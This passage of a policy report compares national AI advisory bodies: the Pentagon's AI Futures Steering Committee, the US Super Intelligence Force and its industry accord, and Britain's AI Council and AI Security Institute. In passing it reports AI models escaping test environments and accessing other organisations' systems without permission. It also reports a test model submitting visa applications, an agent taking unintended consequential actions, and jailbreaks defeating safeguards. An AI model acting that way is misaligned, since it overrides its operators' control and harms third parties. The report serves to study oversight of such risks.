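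A general body would probably begin with the victims. Its members might ask how many hospitals and small companies AI-assisted attacks have hit, whether staff can recognise a fake message, and whether the law covers someone who sells an attack tool built on a public model. They would look for evidence in police records, insurance claims and incident reports. Under its terms, India's AIGEG could look for gaps in regulation and laws that need amending. Australia's group could have advised a bank on testing its own AI security software, but it would have had little to say about attackers because its remit covered only legitimate uses of AI. A general body would likely recommend familiar measures such as staff training, a duty to report attacks, and money to help small organisations update their software.

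An advanced-AI group would ask how attacks might change if AI could do more of the work alone. It could start from the scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues. In one, progress slows, and AI systems in 2030 can do well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days, but people still review important decisions. In another, progress continues at its recent pace, and AI can do many digital tasks that would take a professional a month, with only high-level directions.

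If attacking a network is one of those tasks, a single criminal could direct many month-long intrusions at once. The shortage of skilled attackers would then no longer limit how many organisations come under attack. But defenders could use the same systems to find and repair weaknesses first. The group would need to work out which side gains more at each level of capability, and whether attackers benefit before defenders.

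An expert study group on advanced AI would have to assess cyberattacks that haven't happened yet, which crime statistics don't cover. Its members would need tests of models, including unreleased ones, against realistic networks, as well as intelligence on what other states can do. They would also have to make their findings conditional. For example, they could recommend that if a model completes a month-long intrusion on a test network without help, power grid operators should get access to it before the public does. A general AI policy body has less need for such conditions because it advises on attacks that already happen.

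Some advice would be the same under either remit. For instance, both bodies might want hospitals to install security updates faster. The general body could base the deadline on how quickly attackers exploit new weaknesses today, while the study group would check whether that deadline would still be short enough in 2030.

### Where the remits overlap

Some general bodies also study future risks. In Britain, GO-Science, the government office that advises on all kinds of science, produced *AI Scenarios 2030* with the AI Security Institute and the technology department. They intended the scenarios as a shared baseline for thinking across government. The OECD also doesn't fully separate the two remits. In 2022 it turned a later expert group on national AI policies into an official working party of government delegates, also called AIGO. Its main task is helping governments implement the OECD AI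 Principles, but the OECD's *About AIGO* also lists foresight among its duties.

A general AI policy body that is permitted but not required to study advanced AI may neglect it, because ministers' current requests can displace optional work. AIGEG has a duty to study emerging risks, but "emerging risks" could mean a new kind of fraud as easily as loss of control over AI. A general remit covers advanced AI reliably only if it names future capabilities and requires the body to make a finding about them.

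The boundary also moves, because frontier systems become ordinary over time. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026), which draws on OECD data, shows one reason why.

 

The paper's index of language model prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. The index measures what customers pay to use models through the cloud, so it does not show directly what an attack would cost. But a small criminal gang could plausibly afford an ability that only well-funded organisations could afford two years earlier. It would then be mainly a matter for the general body, the police and regulators.

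A study group's own work goes out of date in the same way. Hobbs and colleagues used information available up to October 2025. Models have improved since then, so even if progress stalled now, AI would be more capable than in their lowest scenario. A remit could address this by defining advanced AI relative to the date of each report and requiring the group to hand subjects over to the general body as the systems come into wide use. Without a handover, both bodies might study the same systems, or each might leave them to the other.

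### A subgroup or a separate group?

A government that already has a general AI body could give some of its members a separate remit for advanced AI. The OECD's AI Futures group follows this approach, as one of several expert groups that advise the working party. It can leave near-term subjects to the other groups and use the OECD's existing data on AI incidents, investment and policy. It also works with the OECD's foresight unit, whose staff know how to build scenarios, and it has an established way to get its findings to government officials.

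The group's resources are modest, however. It meets for ninety minutes every six to eight weeks. By June 2024 it had more than 65 members, so with full attendance and equal speaking time, each would have had less than a minute and a half. Members asked for smaller topic groups, which the co-chairs later planned. The OECD's terms suggest that members commit at least about two and a half hours a month. That is enough time to comment on a draft but hardly enough to investigate a question, and OECD staff wrote the scenario paper.

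A subgroup also depends on its parent. The working party of government delegates reviewed the AI Futures group's first report before publication. In India, the ministry's top civil servant chairs the expert committee and also convenes AIGEG, the body that the committee advises. This makes it easy to pass advice on, but it also means one official could soften or delay an unwelcome finding. A subgroup can't outlast a temporary parent, which rules out hosts such as Australia's five-month group or Sweden's AI Commission.

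A separate group can choose members for this subject alone and publish without a general body's approval. It can also arrange security clearances for a few people rather than a large council, although a body inside a defence ministry, like the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, may find this even easier. However, a separate group needs another secretariat, places more demands on the same specialists and duplicates some work. Van Marum's objection to overlap was reasonable for a council on the opportunities and risks of AI in general, but it would have been weaker against a group focused on future capabilities, since none of the six institutions he named has that as its main subject.

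A subgroup is probably the better first step for a small country with a permanent council of independent experts. It would need its own written remit, paid staff time and the right to publish its findings unaltered. A separate group makes more sense where the general body consists mainly of officials or industry representatives, or where the questions depend heavily on secret information that most of that body's members could not see.

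## What has the United States set up?

Two US bodies come close to being study groups on advanced AI, and both consist of government officials. Congress created the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in December 2025 and told it to study future systems, but there is no public sign that it has met. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. It has met, but its work so far mostly concerns models that companies already have.

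### How the Pentagon committee became law

Senator Rounds's proposal passed as part of the annual defence policy act. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) lists the Senate's draft of that act, S. 2296, as the companion to his bill. Basumallik and colleagues describe the act as one of the few bills Congress has to pass every year, so a proposal that might have waited years for its own vote became law in under five months. According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, House and Senate negotiators released a compromise text in December 2025 with the committee's new name and wider subject. The act became law on 18 December.

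The FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of which aim to speed up adoption. Section 1533, for example, creates a team to write a single framework for assessing and buying AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Pentagon therefore has a team for present systems and a committee for future ones, as supporters of a separate study group want. But the framework for current models is due on 1 June 2027, four months after the committee's report, so the committee has to recommend how to evaluate systems that don't exist yet before the department has agreed how to evaluate the ones it uses.

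### Who sits on the committee?

The Deputy Secretary of Defense chairs the committee together with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer. Congress named eleven other members by post:

- the second-in-command of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau
- the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance
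- the department's chief digital and AI officer.

The Secretary of Defense can add others, including representatives of "innovation centers" in the defence innovation ecosystem. The act defines an innovation ecosystem as a network that includes companies and universities, so the Secretary could probably appoint an outside expert, such as an academic specialist in AI forecasting, but doesn't have to. By contrast, most members of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, came from outside government.

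### What must the committee study?

The text of section 1535, as AGORA reproduces it, gives the members six duties:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, and for reducing their risks
- analyse where AI is heading over several time horizons, including the technologies that could lead to AGI
- assess how US adversaries may develop and use AI, including any attempt to build AGI
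- work out how advanced or general-purpose AI in the department's networks would affect future commanders
- write a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with estimates of the money, staff and infrastructure it would need
- study the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences against it.

The second duty most resembles the work of a study group. Congress requires the members to cover several technologies, including frontier models; world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change; agentic algorithms, which carry out tasks with many steps; and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain in hardware. Members must also look at chip designs and the infrastructure that future systems would need. The list is broad enough to allow for the possibility that today's methods won't lead to AGI.

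Congress did not, however, ask how much AI research AI itself might soon do, although the answer could change every other forecast. The members are free to take this up because they can add technologies to the list. The text also doesn't mention loss of control by name. The closest it comes is the fifth duty, which requires the strategy to include guardrails that preserve "appropriate human decision making" and an assessment of whether people can override AI through technical, policy or operational controls. The committee could read this narrowly and write a section on off switches and chains of command, or read it more broadly and examine whether a more capable system might evade the controls. The broader question is much harder and needs specialists whom the committee may not have.

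The policy and the strategy are also decisions about what the Pentagon should do, rather than findings about AI. This is common for a steering committee, whose members normally direct work in their own organisation. But the same officials will forecast the technology, judge its risks and decide how quickly to adopt it. A separate group of experts could forecast the technology without a programme of its own to defend.

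### Did the Pentagon form it on time?

Congress set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for establishing the committee, but nobody outside the department can say for certain whether it exists. Basumallik and colleagues found no public material by 30 June showing that it existed or had met. In early December there still appears to be no public confirmation, and the committee's report is due in eight weeks.

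The Pentagon may have met the deadline without announcing it. The act does not require it to tell Congress or the public when it forms the committee or when the members meet, and the US law on advisory committees, which generally opens meetings to the public, exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials. Congress does require the Pentagon to brief the defence committees on the team that assesses current models, within 30 days of each major milestone, starting with the team's creation. A similar requirement in section 1535 would have shown by May whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

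In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a staff briefing within 60 days on the plans for the committee, and suggested that the committee concentrate on competition with China. Basumallik and colleagues think that steady interest from even one or a few members of Congress could improve the committee's chances by keeping it high on the Pentagon's list of priorities.

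The committee's chances of success need improving, because the law requires little of it. Members have to meet at least once every three months. If they first met on the day of the deadline and then kept to the minimum, they would meet four times before the report, or three times or fewer if they started later. Congress gave them no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to spur action on software modernisation and autonomous systems, but that some such committees end up sending a signal to Congress more than prompting serious work.

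The department's leaders have also already taken a position on one of the main questions. Hegseth wrote in his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers and users intend.) The committee's co-chair is Hegseth's deputy. The members might still find that imperfect alignment becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, but they would be contradicting their boss in a document that the law requires the department to publish.

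After the report, the committee continues for another eleven months, until 31 December 2027, with nothing further to deliver. The members could use that time to update their forecasts or put the policy into practice, or they could stop work in February. A draft amendment of June 2026, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would make the chief digital and AI officer responsible for leading the department's preparations for the national security implications of AGI and "other forms of highly advanced artificial intelligence". That would put the work in a permanent office instead of a temporary committee, but the office also has to get AI into everyday use, and that work could easily crowd out preparation for the future there too.

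On 18 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the chief digital and AI officer's organisation would be renamed the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change follows the President's instruction on terminology, so it does not mean that the office has started to study superintelligence.

### The accord with AI companies

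The Super Intelligence Force grew out of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

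The companies agreed that anyone training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls. First, developers monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its potential to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and make sure it does not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

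Outside audits are useful, and a study group would want to read them. But the auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers involves sending their findings to the government. The accord improves companies' knowledge of their own models but may not keep officials better informed.

Recent incidents explain the emphasis on break-ins. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls these incidents the "most alarming run" of AI safety failures so far and describes the accord as Washington's response, which formalises industry self-regulation.

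Attendees disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing frontier development, told reporters that the pact was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is compatible with both views, since it creates no new legal requirements but states that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

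### Who leads the force, and what is it for?

Trump announced the force on social media five days later. Its purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Trump also promised it would coordinate the government's efforts and protect American lives, but he named no specific actions and did not say what powers the force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out.

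Four officials lead it:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission.
- Emil Michael, a vice chair of the force, is an under secretary of defence. The Senate confirmed Michael in 2025 as under secretary for research and engineering, a post that also carries a seat on the Pentagon's AI futures committee.
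- Scott Kupor is a former venture capitalist who became director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, in 2025.

Together they have considerable experience of finance, law enforcement and investment, but none is an AI researcher or a professional forecaster. The wider membership adds political weight rather than technical knowledge. It includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

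The best argument for the task force, as for the Pentagon committee, is that its members have the authority to act on their own conclusions. The intelligence director can also see secret information about foreign AI programmes that an outside expert might wait months to read.

### The charter and the 120 days

The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), that started a 120-day window to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. The window closes on about 12 February 2027. The Pentagon committee's report is due less than two weeks earlier, so if both bodies meet their deadlines, the force could use the committee's forecasts but would have very little time to do so.

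The leaders have divided some of the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system through which AI companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules), to give the government early warning. According to Stan, the force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

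A reporting system could eventually be valuable for studying advanced AI. A run of similar incidents across several companies might show that models are getting better at evading controls, long before anyone publishes a paper about it. But analysts would have to look for such trends, and the people running a system built for quick responses may only treat each incident as a problem to close. The system also depends on companies to report voluntarily, since the force has no statutory power to demand reports.

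### What will the science advisers study?

The force gets outside expertise mainly from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, from which it commissioned a report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", and the force also plans to consult frontier model developers, according to Gold.

The advisers could cover each area with or without studying future systems. On cybersecurity, they could describe how criminals use today's models, or estimate when a model might be able to attack a power grid without human help. On biosecurity, they could review the safeguards in current chatbots, or ask what a much more capable system would let an untrained person do. "Model control and accountability" is the most ambiguous of the three. It could mean loss of control over advanced AI, or deciding which company pays when a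 model damages someone else's computer.

None of the three areas has a time horizon. They also leave out employment, the use of AI to speed up AI research, and competition between countries, although Trump gave leadership in AI as the main reason for setting up the force. The short list makes sense because the advisers have less than four months if their report is to inform the force's conclusions, and they probably can't examine more than three well-chosen risks properly in that time. But it leaves nobody responsible for asking how capable AI will be in 2030.

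Readers' trust in the result should depend on who writes it. The council covers much more than AI, so many of its members may know little about frontier models, and those who know most may run AI companies or invest in them. A list of authors and their financial interests would help readers judge the result.

By early December 2026, neither the force nor the science advisers appeared to have published a report. On 6 November, the Justice Department launched a similarly named body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026). That is work for prosecutors and investigators, so this task force isn't a study group either.

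### The aim of avoiding overregulation

The administration has openly favored working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vance praised that preference on the day of the accord, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump promised the same day not to "stifle" the technology.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, describes the case for the force similarly in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. In his account, the United States should lead in identifying new AI threats, especially from adversaries, while resisting overregulation and regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to suit themselves. According to Nguyen, the force has said it will let industry lead on safety while it assesses adversaries' misuse of AI and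 helps shape safety standards.

Avoiding unnecessary rules is a reasonable goal for a government, but it fits poorly with a remit to investigate risk, because investigators who know which remedy their leaders dislike may be slower to report the problems that call for it. The Pentagon committee has the same problem with speed. The bias is easier to correct for in the force's case, since the administration states its preference openly and the advisers' report could set out the risks before anyone discusses remedies.

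The preference is also less settled than it looks. In September, a couple of weeks before the accord, Trump talked about watching the industry closely through the Justice Department, and the department's new task force suggests the idea survived.

### Five warnings about the force

Nguyen expects Clayton to encourage the six companies to form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets standards for its own members. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms and was supervised by Clayton when he was at the Securities and Exchange Commission. No such body for AI had been announced when Nguyen wrote. Nguyen supports the idea but identifies five traps that the force and the new organisation would have to avoid.

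**Who sets the safety standards.** Nguyen argues that the companies, left to themselves, would probably measure whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and how well people can control it. National security officials would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks sensitive personal information. Nguyen wants a national laboratory such as Sandia, or a research centre such as Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to represent the security agencies when the organisation decides what to test. Civil society groups would nominate a body to represent them.

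**Legitimacy.** Six companies judging their own products will not convince the public or US allies. FINRA, by contrast, has thousands of members and a board with directors who represent the public interest. Nguyen proposes a second class of membership for hospitals and banks that use frontier AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the organisation rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or appeal to an overseer appointed by the force. Allies, including the UK AI Security Institute, could comment through a forum.

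The force and the companies need agreed procedures for notifying each other about major security failures. Nguyen cites the OpenAI incident that compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Michael's reporting system is a start toward such procedures.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The accord's controls mostly depend on a company being able to monitor and fix its model, which it can't do once thousands of people have a copy. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and no Chinese developer signed the accord.

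The task force has to protect the US lead over China while making AI safer. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) lists dialogue between the two countries among Nguyen's priorities.

The comparison with FINRA is weaker than Nguyen suggests. Most US brokerage firms have to join FINRA by law, it can fine or expel them, and a federal regulator approves its rules. An AI company that left a voluntary organisation could carry on as before. Nguyen does expect the force to consider whether the organisation needs new executive action or legislation to support it. Without either, members would have little to fear from breaking its standards.

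All five warnings are about governing companies, and they describe the force more as a regulator's partner than as an investigator, which is probably a fair reading of what the White House wants. But the warning about standards also applies to a study group. If the science advisers rely on tests the six companies designed, they will learn most about the dangers those companies already considered important.

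### How the two bodies do on the three tests

The table compares the two bodies using the tests from the beginning of this report: whether the remit explicitly covers future systems, whether members are chosen for their expertise, and whether the government must respond to the findings.

| | AI Futures Steering Committee | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Act of Congress | Presidential announcement and a charter |
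| Future systems in the remit? | Yes, explicitly | Not in the work announced so far |
| Members chosen for expertise? | No, almost all sit by office | No, but science advisers are writing a report for it |
| Must the government answer? | No, though the Pentagon must report to Congress | No such duty announced |
| Deadline | 31 January 2027 | About 12 February 2027 |
| Publication | Required for the unclassified part | No requirement announced |
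| Known meetings | None | First official meeting on 15 October 2026 |

The force's result on the first test could change if officials adopted a definition of "super intelligence" with a high threshold, which would give the force a reason to concentrate on advanced AI. Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to draft a legal definition. The current definition covers AI in general, so the force's members can spend the whole 120 days on present systems and still be doing their job.

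On the third test, a duty to reply would add little for either body, because officials would mostly be replying to their own work. Congress could fix this for the Pentagon committee by asking outsiders, such as an independent panel of AI researchers, to review the published report. For the force, the simplest improvement would be to publish the science advisers' report in full and respond to each finding in writing.

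The Pentagon committee has a much better remit, but the force has the President's attention and has met. Neither is a group of independent experts whose main job is to study AI systems more capable than today's. The science advisers come closest, and their report will be the better guide to whether the administration is thinking about future systems at all.

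## What has the United Kingdom set up?

The United Kingdom does not have an expert study group on advanced AI. From 2019 to 2023 it had a council of part-time advisers on AI in general. The government let the council end and hired researchers to test frontier models instead. Their organisation, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), gets access to some models before their public release, but it does not advise on most of the changes the country would need to make if such models transformed the economy. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham launched an AI Taskforce, which works on growth and public services.

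### The AI Council

The AI Council's members were independent experts who volunteered about two days a quarter. The UK government's *AI Council Terms of Reference* gave them five duties: to connect companies and universities with government, advise on the responsible adoption of AI, share research expertise, work on public perception, and "horizon-scan for new AI technologies". This was a general AI policy remit, although the last duty left room for some work on future systems.

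The Council had an advantage over both US bodies because departments had to respond to its recommendations at its next quarterly meeting. The Council played a key role in the National AI Strategy and the 2023 white paper on AI regulation, according to the UK government's *AI Council* (2023).

The members met for the last time on 21 June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In July the government announced that their terms were coming to an end. Ministers chose to set up a wider group to advise on all the technology department's priorities, including AI. They could instead have invited new members, and the terms of reference allowed existing members a second three-year term.

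Carter reports in *UK Gov Establishing "Wider Group of Expertise" In Lieu of AI Council* that former prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague had called for the government to dissolve the Council that June. They complained that official advisers had missed both the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its use in those models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. The complaint is partly unfair to the Council, because Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, two years before the Council existed. But OpenAI announced GPT-3, which could already write fluent text, in 2020. If Blair and Hague are right, the Council's members had more than two years to alert ministers to language models and failed to do so.

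Blair and Hague wanted the government to get more of its advice from leading technology companies. The government worked closely with these companies, but it also hired people who could check their claims.

### The Frontier AI Taskforce

The government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million in initial funding and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI".

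The taskforce reasoned that AI with better programming skills could make cyberattacks worse, and that AI with a better grasp of biology could increase the risk from biological weapons. Unless a neutral party measured these abilities, the country would be relying on "AI companies marking their own homework". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper for the taskforce's successor, adds that only governments can run tests that depend on very sensitive security knowledge. For example, a tester has to know how to make a weapon to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make one.

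The taskforce also had an expert advisory board. The first seven members were:

- Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report
- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI
- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security
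- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
- Matt Clifford, an investor who was the board's vice chair and helped to prepare that year's AI Safety Summit.

The board's job was to advise a research team, and the progress report does not mention any findings that board members would write themselves. Its membership would have suited a study group, because Bengio and Christiano understood the technology and the three security officials could see intelligence that academics could not.

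Clifford's later career shows how easily experts move between government and the companies it studies. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI, alongside his new role at Anthropic. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). The taskforce had applied the government's usual rules on outside interests and on jobs after public service. A study group on advanced AI would need similar rules, because its members would learn things that an AI company might pay for.

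### What had the taskforce done after eleven weeks?

The progress report quotes Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, who said in May 2023 that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". That was nearly true of Britain, where the technology department employed one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June. The researcher had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to join.

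By September the taskforce's researchers, some of them from DeepMind and Microsoft, had a combined 50 years of experience. Yarin Gal, who leads a machine learning group at Oxford, had agreed to become research director. The taskforce's outside partners included Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised "deep model access", and the prime minister's data science team was helping to supply computing power.

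All of these achievements are inputs, and the report contains no test results or conclusions about how dangerous any model was. That is understandable because the work had recently started from almost nothing, but it shows a disadvantage of the technical approach. A study group can begin with published research and interviews, while a testing team first has to recruit staff, negotiate access and build its equipment.

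### From safety to security

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its founding paper set its focus as the most advanced current AI and "any future developments". In April 2024 its staff tested publicly available language models and found that even basic jailbreaks could get past the models' safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute. By then they had also tested a frontier model before its release.

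In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, saw the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards defence. It criticised this in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, arguing that frontier AI has weaknesses that make it a security risk in itself.

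The institute kept loss of control on its agenda after the name change. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, technology secretary Peter Kyle warned Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. That October, in *AI Security Institute*, the minister Baroness Lloyd (2025) listed the institute's main subjects as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems.

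### Staff, money and access

The AI Security Institute now has over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, more than the original taskforce's initial funding. The HM Treasury announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), does not give the institute's total annual budget. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives a figure of £500 million, but this also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

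The institute has priority access to leading models and tests some of them before release. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister confirmed that the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch. The peer who raised the subject said the testers had found ways around the models' safeguards, including a way to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. According to the peer, Anthropic released the models anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent a launch.

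The AI Security Institute cannot require companies to give it access to their models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. A company can withhold a model from the institute until release, choose not to disclose an incident, or go ahead when government testers disagree with its safety assessment. The committee recommends closing ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of any legal right to see models. Such a right would help, but most leading developers are in the United States or China, and Britain would have little influence over a model that its developer kept within its home country.

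Testers who get access may still be unable to publish everything they learn. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about its use of AI for safety. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides a transcript.

### What the institute has found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the AI Security Institute's first public assessment of how the most capable AI systems are changing, and it draws on two years of tests. Safeguards had improved, but every system tested was still vulnerable, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

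In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a more than fivefold increase each year. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the newest models were well above this trend. The same month, the institute published a study of whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

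The institute has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can use this gap to estimate how long it will have to strengthen its defences after a closed model with a dangerous ability is released and before anyone can download a similar one. If the gap keeps shrinking, governments will have to prepare before the closed model is released.

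The institute's most direct statement on advanced AI is a letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go and whether it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

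The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, they also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun.

The letter is the closest thing Britain has to a study group's findings. It concerns systems that do not exist yet, states how uncertain its claims are, and went straight to the prime minister. Burnham quoted it to a committee of MPs the next day and asked the institute to publish it. Publication depended on his request, whereas a study group's remit could guarantee it.

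### What can an institute do that a study group can't?

Permanent staff can repeat a test over time. Finding that open-weight models were catching up required comparable measurements of many models over more than a year. A study group that reported in 2025 and then disbanded could have described the gap of six to ten months but would not have seen it shrink.

An institute can also study models before their release. Companies are more likely to share an unreleased model with testers they have worked with before than with a temporary group, and the testers need secure computers and specialist skills. According to Baroness Lloyd in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the institute exchanges information with Britain's security agencies and has agreements with its US and Singaporean counterparts. A group that lasts only a few months would struggle to build such relationships.

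Testing can be dangerous. In the summer of 2026 the institute, like OpenAI and Anthropic, reported an incident in which an AI agent took consequential actions that its operators had not intended. An expert group that only reads other people's results would avoid that risk but would not learn first-hand how such incidents happen.

### What does the institute leave to others?

The institute studies models and the harm they could do. It can estimate how much a model would help someone plan a cyberattack, but its tests cannot determine how much risk the country should accept. The MPs on the business committee say the government, which answers to Parliament, must make that decision.

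Much of the law is also outside the institute's remit. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) finds that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but no single body coordinates their work. Experts on loss of control may not be the right people to decide who should compensate a worker whom an AI system wrongly flags for discipline.

The government has set aside £10 million a year to study how AI will change work and how Britain should prepare. The Treasury announced this separately from the institute's money. There are good reasons to separate the subjects, since a specialist in biological weapons has little to add on retraining accountants. But a sudden jump in AI capability would affect security, employment and tax revenue at once, so economists studying jobs would need to hear about it from the institute early. GO-Science considered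 these effects together in its 2023 scenarios, but publishing scenarios does not make anyone responsible for keeping them up to date.

The institute's dependence on companies and ministers could also limit how openly it criticises them. It needs the companies' goodwill to see their models, and it works for the ministers whose policies it might need to criticise. The November letter shows that its directors will give a prime minister an alarming message, but nobody outside government can tell what other messages they have kept private.

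MPs have had trouble arranging to meet the institute too. The Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called, complained that the institute had left its meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when Parliament was in recess. A study group could avoid this problem if its remit required members to give evidence to Parliament when they reported.

### The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce

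On 24 July 2026 Burnham's government announced another AI taskforce, with a very different job from the one in 2023. Its chair is Patrick Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and later a science minister. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives its remit as "to transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity across the country". The taskforce will also direct the government's AI strategy and lead AI adoption in the public sector.

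Advanced AI is not part of that remit. The announcement does not mention advanced or frontier AI, or require the taskforce to forecast capabilities or prepare for loss of control. Vallance could include those subjects in the overall strategy, because a sensible plan for AI in hospitals has to consider what AI will be able to do in five years. But nothing requires this, and the taskforce will have plenty of work on the systems that public services can buy today. The taskforce is a general body, and it is even less like a study group because it must carry out the strategy as well as direct it.

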